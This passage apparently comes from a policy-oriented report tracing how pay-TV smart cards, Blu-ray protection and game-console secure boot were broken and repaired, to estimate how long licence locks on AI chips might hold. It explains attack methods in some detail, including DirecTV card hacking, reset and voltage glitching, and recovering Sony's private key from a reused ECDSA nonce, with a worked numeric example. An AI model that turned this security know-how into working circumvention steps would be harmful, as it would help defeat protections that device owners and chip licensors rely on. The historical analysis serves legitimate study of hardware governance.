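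By then Intel had removed SGX from its consumer chips, starting with its 11th-generation Core processors. A moderator on CyberLink's forum wrote in October 2021 that the licence for Ultra HD playback required hardware protection and that SGX was the only kind available, so PowerDVD could not support the new chips. CyberLink's *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* advises customers to keep an older PC, and to check whether an update to Windows or Intel's drivers would remove SGX before installing it. Because AACS LA had made its restriction depend on a component that another company could discontinue for its own reasons, some people who had bought the discs, the drive and the software could no longer play the discs, while anyone with an unprotected copy was unaffected.

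### How a television card works

A satellite sends the same signal to everyone beneath it, so a pay-television company has to scramble its channels and control who can unscramble them. To unscramble a channel, the receiver needs a control word, a short key that typically changes about every ten seconds. The broadcaster encrypts each control word and sends it alongside the programme in an entitlement control message, which the receiver passes to the subscriber's smart card, a plastic card containing a small computer. If the card's records show that the subscriber has paid for the channel, the card decrypts the control word and returns it to the receiver.

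A second kind of message, the entitlement management message, changes those records. It is addressed to a single card or a group of cards, and adds a channel when a subscriber pays for it or removes all channels when the subscriber stops paying. Pirates therefore wanted to rewrite the card to decrypt control words for every channel and ignore any message removing access.

They had a financial reason to try. In NNBW's *DirecTV warns local customers to be weary*, a DirecTV investigator said that a subscription cost $19 to $85 a month and a hacked card could be worth $300. Many pirates kept the cheapest subscription and used the card to watch everything else, which saved them up to $66 a month. At that rate, a $300 card paid for itself in about five months.

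### DirecTV's cards and the attack of January 2001

DirecTV launched in 1994. Its first cards were based on one that the British broadcaster BSkyB was using, and pirates in Europe had completely broken the BSkyB card by 1995, according to *Pirate decryption*, an encyclopedia article. A second generation, the H card, came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) says that pirates had been using hacked cards for four years by January 2001, so they probably broke the H card within months of its release. Much of the hacking took place in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate and selling hacked cards was not a crime.

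DirecTV could reprogram cards through the satellite signal. At first it broadcast a program that searched each card for the pirates' code and damaged any card that had it. The pirates then made their altered cards read-only so that DirecTV could not write to them.

DirecTV then sent a few bytes of data to every H card and, at the same time, reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. Pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again. DirecTV sent 63 of these updates, and by November 2000 the pirates had realised that the bytes formed a program, which they had been installing on their own cards piece by piece.

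On Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV activated the program. It wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that accepts data only once, which made the damage permanent. Nobody outside the company knows exactly how many cards it destroyed. The Register reported thousands, Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeated an estimate of 100,000, and the Los Angeles Business Journal reported hundreds of thousands.

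The success did not last. The attack reportedly did not affect pirates who were using a PC to imitate a card. Within months, Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found websites full of advertisements for repairs. Hacked versions of the third-generation card, the HU, were on sale before the attack, less than two years after the HU replaced the H card in new receivers. DirecTV's spokesman, Robert Mercer, called such countermeasures "a short-term solution".

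The longer-term solution was to replace the cards. In 2002 DirecTV introduced a fourth generation, the P4, and Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reported a plan to send out more than 15 million within six months. Customers put the new card into their existing receiver, and a special channel showed them how. Once they had switched, DirecTV could stop sending messages that the older cards understood, which would make all hacked cards of those generations useless, even those their owners had repaired.

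The P4 seems to have been much more secure than its predecessors. A student doing temporary work at DirecTV's law firm took confidential documents about the card's design and allegedly sent them to hacker websites, but the sites' users apparently could not use them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Man Pleads Guilty in Theft of DirecTV Secrets*. InternetNews' *Encryption Trade Secret Bust Nets College Student*, from the same period, called the P4 the only DirecTV card that pirates had not broken.

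Evidence for later years is thinner. A Wikipedia article from 2006 says that DirecTV was on its fifth generation of cards and was introducing a new generation about every two years. In 2008 NDS, which had helped design the P4, claimed a "current record of zero piracy" in a statement quoted by World Screen's *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims*. NDS had an interest in saying so, and its claim covered its technology in general, but it does suggest that the last cards stayed secure for years, while earlier ones had lasted months. Better chips and regular replacement probably both helped. A pirate who spent a year breaking one card might have little time to profit before it was replaced.

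### What the courts decided about NDS

Pay-television companies also accused one another of helping the pirates. DirecTV sued NDS, its own supplier, in September 2002. EchoStar, which ran the rival Dish Network, sued NDS in 2003 for up to $2 billion, alleging that NDS had reverse-engineered its smart cards and leaked the results on the internet. NagraStar, a competing card supplier, joined EchoStar's suit. Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008) reports that EchoStar had to replace more than 9 million cards.

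NDS had employed people who knew how to do what EchoStar alleged. One was Christopher Tarnovsky, a former pirate who has claimed to have created DirecTV's January 2001 countermeasure. Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty* reported that another company in the same corporate group had paid his wages. NDS's chief executive testified that this was to hide Tarnovsky's identity from pirates who might want to kill him. NagraStar was itself paying a Canadian pirate, Ron Ereiser, to help it fight piracy.

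In May 2008 the jury found that NDS had broken anti-piracy law but rejected EchoStar's main claim, about a December 2000 internet posting. The jury set actual damages at $45.69, the price of one smart card, or alternatively $1,500 in statutory damages. NDS described the violation as a single incident involving a test card. An appeals court upheld the finding in 2010 but decided that EchoStar had lost on all the important issues and therefore owed NDS its legal costs. EchoStar eventually paid $18.9 million, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation*.

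The courts therefore did not establish that NDS caused the piracy of EchoStar's cards. But the case shows that a card maker had the skills and equipment to break a competitor's product, and had used them at least once. Estimates of how long a restriction will last should include rival manufacturers among the possible attackers.

### Sharing a card, then sharing the picture

Pirates who cannot alter a card can still use a valid one. In card sharing, a subscriber connects a valid card to a computer, which sends each control word over the internet to other people's receivers as soon as the card decrypts it. Those receivers pick up the scrambled channel from the satellite themselves. A typical control word is eight bytes long, so a very slow connection is enough.

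The card works as designed, and its secrets never leave it. Broadcasters can respond by tying each card to one receiver, so that the card encrypts the control word again with a key that only that receiver has. They can also look for cards that receive implausibly many requests, but only if something in the home reports back to them.

In restreaming, a subscriber lets an ordinary receiver decrypt the channel, then captures the picture and sends that over the internet rather than the control words. A high-definition channel needs roughly a million times as much data as its control words, so restreaming became practical on a large scale only with fast home broadband. Viewers need no dish, card or receiver. HDCP is supposed to prevent the capture, but converters that defeat it are easy to get.

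A new generation of cards does not stop restreaming, because restreaming does not require breaking the card. The broadcaster has to identify the subscription feeding the stream, for example by hiding a different mark in each subscriber's picture, and then cancel it. A card can remain unbroken for ten years while piracy of the channels it protects continues, so its record is better evidence of how well chips resist attack than of how well the whole system prevents piracy.

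### What renewal depends on

DirecTV could recover from breaks because its satellite signal reached every card in use. Pirates could not avoid the signal because they needed it to watch anything. It travelled in only one direction, and DirecTV's spokesman admitted that the company could not tell whether a particular person was using a hacked card, but the company could still send out a program that destroyed one. AACS LA could reach players only through new discs and the updates that owners chose to install, and it had no way to disable a key that SlySoft had already copied into AnyDVD.

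The broadcaster could also withhold future programmes, which are most of what a television subscriber pays for. A pirate whose card stops working on Sunday misses next week's match. A Blu-ray disc already holds the whole film when the customer takes it home, so AACS LA could only threaten that future discs would not play. This mattered little to anyone who was happy with the films they had or could wait for the next version of AnyDVD.

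Expiring licences of the kind CNAS suggests would make AI chips more like DirecTV's cards, because each chip would regularly need a new licence from the licensor. But a company would still have any model it had trained on unlocked chips before a licence expired, much as an old disc stays readable.

Renewal also costs money, and DirecTV had a steady income to cover it. The U.S. Department of Justice put the cost of developing the P4 at more than $25 million, which is less than two dollars for each of the 15 million cards in the swap. Making and mailing the cards must have cost far more. But DirecTV's 10 million customers would have paid it $190 million a month even if they had all bought the cheapest package, and DirecTV itself benefited from the new cards it paid for.

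Blu-ray manufacturers were paid once for each player, and any later update was an expense that mainly benefited the film studios. Replacing millions of players whenever someone compromised one was not feasible. Nvidia likewise sells AI chips outright, for tens of thousands of dollars each, so a scheme that relied on replacing compromised chips would need someone to agree in advance to pay for the replacements.

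## Secure boot in game consoles from the first Xbox to the Nintendo Switch

A console maker may sell its console at a loss and recover the money from games, so it needs its restriction to hold for years. It cannot mail customers a new processor the way DirecTV mailed new cards. *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) lists three things Microsoft wanted to keep off the first Xbox: copied games, unlicensed programs (which hobbyists call homebrew), and Linux, the free operating system that would have let buyers use the subsidised console as a cheap PC.

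The main defence is secure boot, which engineers also call a chain of trust because each stage relies on the earlier ones having worked correctly. If any stage lets altered code run, that code can skip all later checks.

### From boot ROM to game

An Xbox 360's processor starts by running its boot ROM, which reads the next stage from an ordinary flash memory chip on the circuit board, decrypts it and checks Microsoft's signature. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, an account by the hacker GliGli, describes the later stages. The second stage turns on circuits that encrypt the main memory with a key that changes at every start, so tapping the memory's wiring reveals nothing useful. It then loads a third stage and compares that stage's hash, a short number calculated from all of its code, with the expected value. The third stage loads the operating system and stops if its hash matches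 that of either of two faulty versions from 2006.

The operating system includes a hypervisor, a small program with more authority than anything else on the machine. It lets the processor run only signed code and prevents anyone from changing that code once it is in memory. The game starts only after the hypervisor is running. During some updates, Microsoft burns fuses inside the processor, and the start-up code reads them and refuses older software. This stops an owner from going back to a version with a known flaw.

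Attackers have found faults at almost every point in such chains:

| Console and launch | Date of break | What failed | Could an update repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, November 2001 | May 2002 | A secret key crossed a readable bus | No, Microsoft had to change a chip |
| Xbox, revised model | Two weeks after release | The new secret leaked too, and the new hash was weak | No, and Microsoft did not change the chip again |
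| Xbox 360, November 2005 | 2006 | Software in the disc drive | Not reliably |
| Xbox 360 | December 2006, published February 2007 | The hypervisor | Yes, in January 2007 |
| Xbox 360 | August 2011 | A hash comparison, under glitching | No |
| Wii, November 2006 | December 2007 | Exposed memory and a faulty hash comparison | Only in part |
| PlayStation 3, November 2006 | August 2010 | The operating system's USB code | Yes, within weeks |
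| PlayStation 3 | December 2010 | Sony's signatures revealed its private keys | Only if the owner updated |
| Switch, March 2017 | April 2018 | The boot ROM | No, only new hardware |

### The first Xbox

Microsoft built the Xbox quickly from PC parts. According to Copetti's *Xbox 360*, neither Intel nor Nvidia would share its designs, which limited how far Microsoft could adapt their chips. Microsoft therefore put the boot ROM in a support chip instead of the processor. Every time the console started, the boot ROM's contents travelled to the processor over a bus, the wiring between chips. The contents included the key that decrypted the next stage, and this key was the same in every Xbox.

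Microsoft's developers thought the Xbox's bus was too fast for anyone to tap. Commercial equipment for doing so cost more than $25,000. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) reported doing it in three weeks of spare time with a home-made circuit board that cost about $50. Huang was a doctoral student at MIT and already had a suitable programmable chip from his thesis work.

The boot ROM decrypted the next stage and then checked only its last four bytes, which was meant to stop anyone with the key from running altered code. This check works with some ciphers, because a change anywhere in the encrypted code garbles everything after it. But Microsoft used RC4, which decrypts each byte independently, so someone could alter the code and leave the last four bytes correct. Huang had found an unused copy of the start-up code in the flash memory and taken it for a decoy, but Steil thought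 Microsoft had left it there by accident. It was an older version that used RC5, a cipher with which the check would have worked, so Microsoft had apparently switched ciphers without noticing that this broke the check.

Microsoft threw away thousands of finished support chips and ordered new ones with a different key and a proper hash step. But it built the hash from TEA, a very small cipher that a standard textbook warned against using for hashing. Flipping two particular bits left the hash unchanged. The Xbox Linux Project read out the new boot ROM two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. Microsoft decided a third version of the chip would cost too much.

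The group also attacked the games, at the far end of the chain. Games carried signatures that nobody could forge, but they also read saved games, which players could edit. Several games mishandled saved games with overlong player names, and because Microsoft ran games with full control of the machine, a bug in one game exposed the whole machine. The hackers used this to replace font files on the hard disk, which the console's menu program loaded without checking them.

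Microsoft fixed the menu program, but the hackers reinstalled the old version. When Microsoft blocked that version, they used a second program with the same fault, and when Microsoft blocked that too, they used a third. Microsoft could not block the third because games with online features ran it every time they started. A maker may be unable to block a program it knows is faulty if legitimate customers still need it.

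### The Xbox 360

Microsoft had more control over the Xbox 360's chips and put the boot ROM and keys inside the processor. Pirates bypassed the chain of trust by reprogramming the disc drive, which has its own small processor and reports whether a disc is an original. The signature checks worked correctly throughout, but they only verify who wrote the code, so a copied game with Microsoft's valid signature passes whether or not the customer paid for it. Microsoft banned modified consoles from its online service, though GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* found that people with copied games could still get online fairly easily.

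The hypervisor flaw was more serious. Games request services from the hypervisor by number, and the hypervisor has to reject numbers that are out of range. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) explained that the hypervisor checked only the lower half of a 64-bit number but then used all of it. An update on 31 October 2006 introduced the flaw. The discoverer had unsigned code running by 16 November and demonstrated it publicly on 30 December. Microsoft received the details on 3 January 2007 and released a fix six days later. Consoles that installed the fix were safe from this flaw, but until 2011 every known way of running unsigned code on an Xbox 360 depended on starting one of the two hypervisor versions that contained it.

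GliGli's reset glitch, published in August 2011, did not depend on a software bug. A pulse on the processor's reset line, too short to restart it, could make a hash comparison return a match when the hashes differed, so an altered boot stage ran as if it had passed the check. Hackaday's *Run Unsigned Code on Any Xbox* (2011) reported that the glitch worked on all Xbox 360 models. About a quarter of attempts succeeded, so the console kept restarting until one did, which could take minutes. On the newer models, the affected stage ran before any code that read the revocation fuses, so Microsoft could not use the fuses to block the attack.

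The glitch attack initially required someone to install a chip in each console, but it later became easier and cheaper. Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details* describes how hobbyists made the glitch much faster and then, from about 2021, looked for a way to send the pulse from a controller already inside the console, so that no added chip was needed. An estimate of the effort and money an attack requires can thus become outdated even when the hardware stays the same. Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* notes that Microsoft's next console, the Xbox One, resisted reset glitching and lasted more than a decade before someone broke it by disturbing the processor's voltage.

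The Xbox 360's hypervisor itself held up well. In *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, Miceli (2025) called it one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft had ever written, with only one known software bug before the one he exploited. He published his attack, which starts from a faulty saved game, in March 2025, more than nineteen years after the console went on sale.

### Early code that no update reaches: the Wii and the Switch

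Nintendo's Wii checked the signatures on most software when the owner installed it, but not each time it ran. The signature-checking code also mistakenly compared hashes as text, in which a zero byte marks the end, so it ignored everything after the first zero. A hacker known as bushing first demonstrated unsigned code on a Wii in December 2007, about thirteen months after launch. His group had accessed protected memory by interfering with the memory chip's address lines.

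Nintendo could correct the comparison in later stages but not in the early start-up code of consoles it had already made. Bushing and his colleagues, who later called themselves fail0verflow, estimated that about 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold by the end of 2010 had the flawed code. They counted nine updates in three years, eight of them mainly to close security holes. In the Chaos Communication Congress talk *Console Hacking 2010* (2010), they said a million people had used their tool for installing homebrew, a little over one per cent of owners. The tool was free and easy to use, so most owners had presumably either never heard of it or did not want it.

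The Switch's secure boot failed at its first stage. In April 2018, thirteen months after launch, the researcher Kate Temkin and others disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of its Nvidia processor. The boot ROM has a recovery mode that accepts data over USB when the normal software is damaged. This mode did not properly check the length of one kind of request, so the incoming data could overwrite memory and change what the processor ran next. Because this happened before the first signature check, even well-designed later stages could not prevent it.

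Nintendo could fix the fault only in consoles that had not left the factory, and it soon began selling corrected ones. By the end of March 2018 it had already sold nearly 18 million consoles with the fault, and their owners can still run any software they choose on them.

### How Sony gave away its private keys

The PlayStation 3 (PS3) went unbroken longer than any other console of its generation. The first break that ordinary people could use was PSJailbreak, a USB device that went on sale in August 2010. It exploited a mistake in how the operating system read information about attached USB devices, and it let owners run games copied to the hard disk. Like the Xbox 360, the PS3 had a hypervisor, but the PS3's did not require code to be signed. A member of the hacking group fail0verflow said that an attacker could break 20 per cent of the security and get 100 per cent of what Sony wanted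 to prevent.

Sony corrected the mistake within weeks, but hackers found a way to reinstall the older software. Sony's repair centres put consoles into a service mode with a special USB device, which the consoles recognised using a symmetric key. The hackers copied this key from a PS3 they had broken into and made their own service devices.

bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010) presented a much worse failure in *Console Hacking 2010* on 29 December 2010. They first had to read code that Sony kept encrypted inside a separate security processor. The routine that loaded the list of revoked software copied the list without checking its length, and they exploited this flaw to gain access. They could then examine how Sony signed the code.

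Sony used ECDSA, a standard public-key signature scheme. Each signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*. To produce them, the signer needs the hash of the software, *z*, the private key, *d*, and a secret random number, *k*. The signer calculates *r* from *k* in a way that nobody can practically reverse, and then calculates

*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*) / *k* mod *n*

where *n* is a fixed public number. Someone with the software and its signature knows everything in this equation except *d* and *k*. One equation cannot settle two unknowns. A second signature doesn't help if the signer has chosen a new *k*, because there are then two equations and three unknowns. Sony used the same *k* every time.

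To see the consequence in a small example, let *n* be 23, the private key *d* be 7, *k* be 5 and *r* be 9. For a program whose hash *z* is 4, *z* + *r*·*d* is 4 + 63 = 67, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 23. Dividing by *k* modulo 23 means finding the number that gives the same remainder when multiplied by 5. That number, *s*, is 18, because 5 × 18 = 90, which also leaves 21. For a second program, whose hash is 10, the same steps give an *s* of 10.

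An attacker sees that both signatures have the same *r*, which gives away the repeated *k*. Multiplying both sides of each equation by *k* gives, modulo 23:

18*k* = 4 + 9*d*

10*k* = 10 + 9*d*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *d* and leaves 8*k* = −6, which is the same as 17 modulo 23. So *k* = 5, since 8 × 5 = 40, which is 17 modulo 23. Putting 5 into the first equation gives 90 = 4 + 9*d*, so 9*d* = 86, which is also 17 modulo 23. Only *d* = 7 fits, because 9 × 7 = 63 is 17 modulo 23, and the attacker now has the private key. Sony's numbers were far longer, but the algebra is the same and a computer finishes it almost instantly.

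Fail0verflow could now sign several kinds of PS3 software with signatures that no console could distinguish from Sony's. They did not yet have the keys for games or the hypervisor. Four days after the talk, George Hotz, already well known for unlocking the iPhone, published what SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) called the PS3's root key.

### Why Sony could not withdraw the keys

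A PS3 checks a signature against a public key it already holds, without contacting Sony. Rejecting everything signed with a leaked key would also have blocked the genuine software that Sony had signed with it. Sony could have listed the genuine programs as exceptions, but anyone who wanted unofficial software could decline the update that contained the list. Sony could not update two of the earliest start-up stages. It could update the others as far as the hypervisor, but its specification included no way to revoke their old versions.

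Sony could still move owners who installed its updates to new keys. According to GamesIndustry.biz, version 3.60 of the system software blocked the signatures that fail0verflow's tools produced and changed the encryption keys, so that new games would not run on older versions. Sony also revised the hardware and shut hacked consoles out of its online network. Consoles running version 3.56 or later could not run unofficial code, and by late 2012 most consoles in active use were probably in this group. Owners who had stayed on 3.55 or earlier could still run unofficial code, but they gave up online play and had to wait for pirates to adapt new games.

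In October 2012, the key to the PS3's first start-up stage leaked, which let pirates decrypt every future update and find the newer keys inside. Sony could not change the leaked key because even a PS3 bought in 2006 has to be able to decrypt the latest update. The key did not let pirates sign software for updated consoles.

The proposed licences for AI chips also depend on a private key that stays with the licensor. Sony kept its private keys out of the console but exposed them through a mistake in its own signing process. A licensor would need to get its signing process right from the start, and to decide before selling any chips how the chips would switch to a new key if the old one leaked.

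### Do pirates depend on hobbyists?

As a guest in fail0verflow's 2010 talk, Michael Steil argued that "Linux is inevitable" because people will break a device to run Linux if its maker does not allow it. His table showed how long a dozen or so devices had lasted, including four months for the Xbox, twelve months for the Xbox 360 and eleven days for the iPhone. He said that hobbyists who wanted Linux or homebrew had broken nearly all of them, and that piracy was a side effect. Fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015* took a similar view, saying of pirates that "they inevitably leech off of those efforts".

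The PS3 offers a rough test of whether allowing Linux delays hacking, because Sony allowed it at first and later removed it. The console's OtherOS feature let owners install Linux, though without full use of the graphics chip. In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without OtherOS. Hotz got into the hypervisor in January 2010, after five weeks' work on a console that had been on sale for more than three years, according to The Register's *Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open* (2010). Sony responded by removing OtherOS from older consoles in April, and PSJailbreak followed in August. Steil therefore measured the PS3's resistance from the release of the slim model, which gives about twelve months, the same as the Xbox 360, instead of nearly four years. In *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010), he also suggested that the PS3 might never have been hacked if Sony had left OtherOS alone.

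The dates are consistent with Steil's explanation, but also with others. Hotz's method was unreliable and led to no usable product. PSJailbreak was a commercial device for copying games, and Steil acknowledged that this was the first time a company had broken a system before hobbyists did. Nobody in fail0verflow knew who had made it. If its development took more than a few months, as one reader of Steil's post thought likely, it began before Sony removed Linux from the older consoles. OtherOS also helped attackers, because it let Hotz work from inside Linux on the PS3.

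Steil's table also leaves out breaks that do not suit the argument. People hacked the Xbox 360's disc drive in 2006 to play copied games, and chips that let the Wii play them appeared early in its life. Fail0verflow acknowledged both and said they did not care about piracy. Some of the table's times are also hard to interpret. It gives the Wii one month, although bushing's demonstration came a year later. The PlayStation 2 is probably the best counterexample, because Sony officially supported Linux on it and pirates broke it anyway.

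Allowing Linux probably delayed the breaking of Sony's security by giving skilled hobbyists less reason to attack it, but it could not stop people who expected to make money from copied games. Steil's 2005 advice seems sounder than his prediction. He thought Microsoft had made a mistake by using a single restriction against Linux users, homebrew programmers and pirates, because it gave groups with little in common a reason to work together. An AI chip that prevented researchers from running ordinary software in order to stop a few very large training runs would likewise give those researchers a reason to help the companies behind the runs break the restriction. A narrower rule would antagonize fewer people, although the companies it affected could afford to hire experts of the kind who often helped console pirates for free.

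## How long the Xbox One, PlayStation 5 and Switch 2 held

Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo designed their later consoles knowing how the earlier ones had failed. The Xbox One came out in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its start-up sequence until March 2026. The PlayStation 5 (PS5) came out in November 2020 and lasted about two years before its first public jailbreak, a way to bypass the maker's limits on software. The Switch 2 came out in June 2025 and lasted about sixteen months. The Xbox One looks far stronger on these figures, but it may have attracted fewer attackers, and its break was of a different kind.

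### An attack had to cost more than ten games

The Xbox One's designers treated the owner as an attacker with a limited budget. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarises a talk by Chen, they trusted only the main processor chip, because its features were too small for anyone to alter economically. They assumed that an owner could tap every pin on that chip and forge anything it read from flash memory, the disc drive, the hard disk or main memory. They did not try to stop someone with a semiconductor maker's analysis equipment. They wanted any attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, which would be a trivial sum to the owner of an AI accelerator.

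A price target works only against attacks that cost money for each console. Software exploits don't, so Microsoft also needed to be able to fix flaws as they were found. The abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes every layer of the console's software as disposable. Microsoft could replace any layer, and the keys changed between versions, so breaking one version did not help anyone decrypt the next. Sony had lost the ability to repair the PS3 this way once the key to its first start-up stage leaked.

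A small security processor inside the main chip starts first and checks each later stage of startup. It uses one-time fuses to block older software, and it makes each key available only during the stage that needs it. The chip also encrypts main memory, as the Xbox 360's did. When a game loads, the chip decrypts it and encrypts it again with a different key before placing it in memory.

The security processor's boot ROM was the only layer Microsoft could not replace, so it kept the code very short, at about 19 kilobytes. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, mike_hearn, said that Microsoft wrote this code itself and disabled the signals that normally show a chip's progress through startup. It also ran parts of the code with limited privileges, so that skipping one instruction would not give an attacker control of the whole machine.

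The boot ROM also pauses for random lengths of time. A glitch has to coincide with one particular instruction, and the pauses change when that instruction runs. If it were equally likely to run at any of a thousand moments, an attacker who always glitched at the same moment would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Glitching is still possible, but the delays multiply the number of attempts needed, and requiring a second glitch multiplies it again.

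### Two glitches in one start-up

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented his "Bliss" attack at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. According to mike_hearn, someone first had to recover the boot ROM's code by examining the chip under an electron microscope, and the code turned out to contain no bugs. Gaasedelen therefore had to make correct code run incorrectly, which he did by briefly lowering the chip's voltage twice during a single start-up. The first glitch stopped the security processor from turning on its memory protection. The second disrupted the copying of data from flash memory, which gave him control before the chip had checked any signature.

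Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1 per cent, so both succeed in about one start-up in 10,000. If each attempt took one second, the average wait would be nearly three hours. The Xbox 360's reset glitch succeeded about one time in four. Gaasedelen had to find the right settings before he could expect even the one-in-10,000 rate, and his automated searches ran from about 100,000 restarts into the millions.

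Microsoft cannot fix the flaw with an update, but Pure Xbox (2026) reported that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or One X. Microsoft had apparently expected such attacks, since *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) listed glitch protection as a feature of the One X. According to a Hacker News discussion, Gaasedelen speculated that someone might be able to use a glitch to switch off the newer protection.

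The break came too late to matter commercially. Microsoft had replaced the Xbox One with the Xbox Series consoles in 2020, and had presumably already made nearly all the money it would ever make from Xbox One games. The attack also requires several hardware modifications, and nobody has packaged it for ordinary owners. A manufacturer could probably build a chip to automate it, but this would break American law, and the only customers would be owners of an obsolete console. Archivists may benefit more than pirates because, according to TechSpot, access to the firmware would help preserve the console's software after its online services close.

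### Better engineering or fewer attackers?

The number of restarts Gaasedelen needed is good evidence that the boot ROM was hard to attack. It doesn't show why the console lasted twelve years, because nobody knows how many equally capable people tried before him, or for how long.

One possible explanation is that Microsoft gave hobbyists a legitimate alternative. Steil had suggested that official Linux support delayed the hacking of the PlayStation 2. In 2007 several Xbox hackers took a similar idea to Microsoft. Huang, who posts as bunnie, wrote in a comment under his *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft* that they had a long talk with the company's security architects about separating anti-piracy measures from code signing, so that the next console could run homebrew.

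The Xbox One eventually got a developer mode that did roughly this. Owners of ordinary consoles can switch it on and run their own software, but Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation* says that retail games will not run until the owner switches back. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* recalled a Microsoft developer describing the mode as a deliberate deterrent to hacking.

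Developer mode left hobbyists with less to gain from breaking the console's security. In 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, a software exploit for the Xbox One and Xbox Series. De Meo explained in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it gave users control of the sealed-off part of the system where apps run, but did not allow piracy. Developer mode already offered this control. Microsoft soon fixed the flaw and blocked the app that the exploit relied on, according to Xbox One Research (2024).

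The dates fit this explanation poorly, though. Microsoft promised the mode in August 2013, according to Windows Central's *Xbox Dev Mode turns any Xbox One console into a development kit* (2016), but did not open a preview until 30 March 2016. The Xbox One's security therefore held for 28 months after launch without an outlet for hobbyists, whereas the Xbox 360's hypervisor had failed within about twelve months. Some hobbyists may have been waiting for Microsoft to keep its promise, but probably not all of them.

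Pirates may have had little reason to hack the Xbox One. A Hacker News commenter argued that pirates, cheaters and archivists could use other platforms, and that Microsoft's best security measure was making a console nobody cared enough to hack. Many Xbox One games were also available on PC, where copying them was easier. Sony sold roughly twice as many PlayStation 4s as Microsoft sold Xbox Ones, so an attacker who wanted customers or attention would have done better to hack Sony's console.

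The PlayStation 4 (PS4) is the best available comparison. It came out in the same month as the Xbox One, was more popular and had no official outlet for homebrew. Chen counted it as unbroken in 2019, although people had been running copied games on PS4s with older firmware since early 2018. But Prado, in *Breaking the console*, found no widely documented public break of the PS4's hardware root of trust. So a popular console with no outlet for hobbyists could still keep its root of trust intact for more than a decade, which favours engineering as the explanation for how long the Xbox One's lasted. The comparison is less helpful for the layers above the root of trust. Hackers repeatedly broke the PS4's software but not the part of the Xbox One that runs games, and either better design or lower demand could explain the difference.

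A record of failed attempts would help to separate the explanations. If several skilled teams had each spent a year on the Xbox One and given up, the engineering would be the main reason it held. The prices buyers offered for working exploits would indicate demand. It would also help to see the same security design in a product that people badly wanted to break. The Xbox Series consoles do not provide that test, because mike_hearn's impression in March 2026 was that nobody had even investigated them. Microsoft's treatment of developer mode could also be informative, since another Hacker News commenter said the company had begun to clamp down on people who used the mode only for emulators and homebrew. If developer mode had been keeping people from attacking the console, the number of attackers should have risen afterwards, but one demonstration by a researcher who wanted a challenge is not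 enough to show that it did.

Engineering probably explains most of the boot ROM's resistance, and low demand for unlocked consoles probably explains much of the rest. Only the engineering would carry over to an AI chip, because there would be plenty of demand for unlocked AI chips.

### The PlayStation 5 and its boot ROM keys

Attackers were more interested in the PS5. Its first public jailbreak, in October 2022, relied on a flaw in its web browser software and gave access to little beyond a debug menu. It worked on firmware 4.03, and Sony had already fixed the flaw in newer versions, according to De Meo's *PlayStation 5 Has Been Jailbroken; Exploit Grants Access to Debug Settings*. Other software exploits followed, including one against the hypervisor in the earliest firmware.

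On 31 December 2025, news spread that the keys in the PS5's boot ROM had leaked. HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* said that hackers had essentially cracked the console and that custom firmware and copied games were likely to follow soon. But Gfinity Esports' *The PS5 Inches Closer to a Full Jailbreak After ROM Keys Leak* noted that the keys alone did not let anyone run unsigned code.

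The cautious account is right, because these keys, like the PS3 key that leaked in 2012, decrypt Sony's software but cannot sign a replacement. They decrypt the bootloader, the first stage that the boot ROM loads, so researchers can read its code and look for mistakes. Sony cannot withdraw the leaked keys from machines it has already sold, because they are fixed in the hardware. The hacking group fail0verflow had already claimed in November 2021 to have PS5 root keys that decrypted the firmware, according to The Verge's *A pair of PS5 hacks could be the first steps towards jailbreaking* (2021), and that did not amount to a jailbreak either.

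Hackers made a great deal of progress in 2026, but apparently by other means. On 6 March the security researcher Andy Nguyen showed a PS5 running Linux and playing the PC version of *Grand Theft Auto V*, and the software for starting Linux later became public, according to GTA BOOM (2026). At the end of September a jailbreak called Relapse appeared, which covered firmware 7.00 to 13.60 and the newer PS5 Pro (Antipov, 2026, *PS5 взломали почти до самой свежей прошивки*). It already ran the latest games, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026).

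Sony closed the hole with version 14.10. Within weeks a developer demonstrated what seemed to be another serious flaw in that version but kept the details private, and Sony released 14.20. Harper (2026), in *Sony Patches PS5 Again*, wrote that hackers were breaking new firmware nearly as fast as Sony could release it. Around the start of December, Sony released another update days after a hacker hinted at a new jailbreak (GamesRadar+, *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak*).

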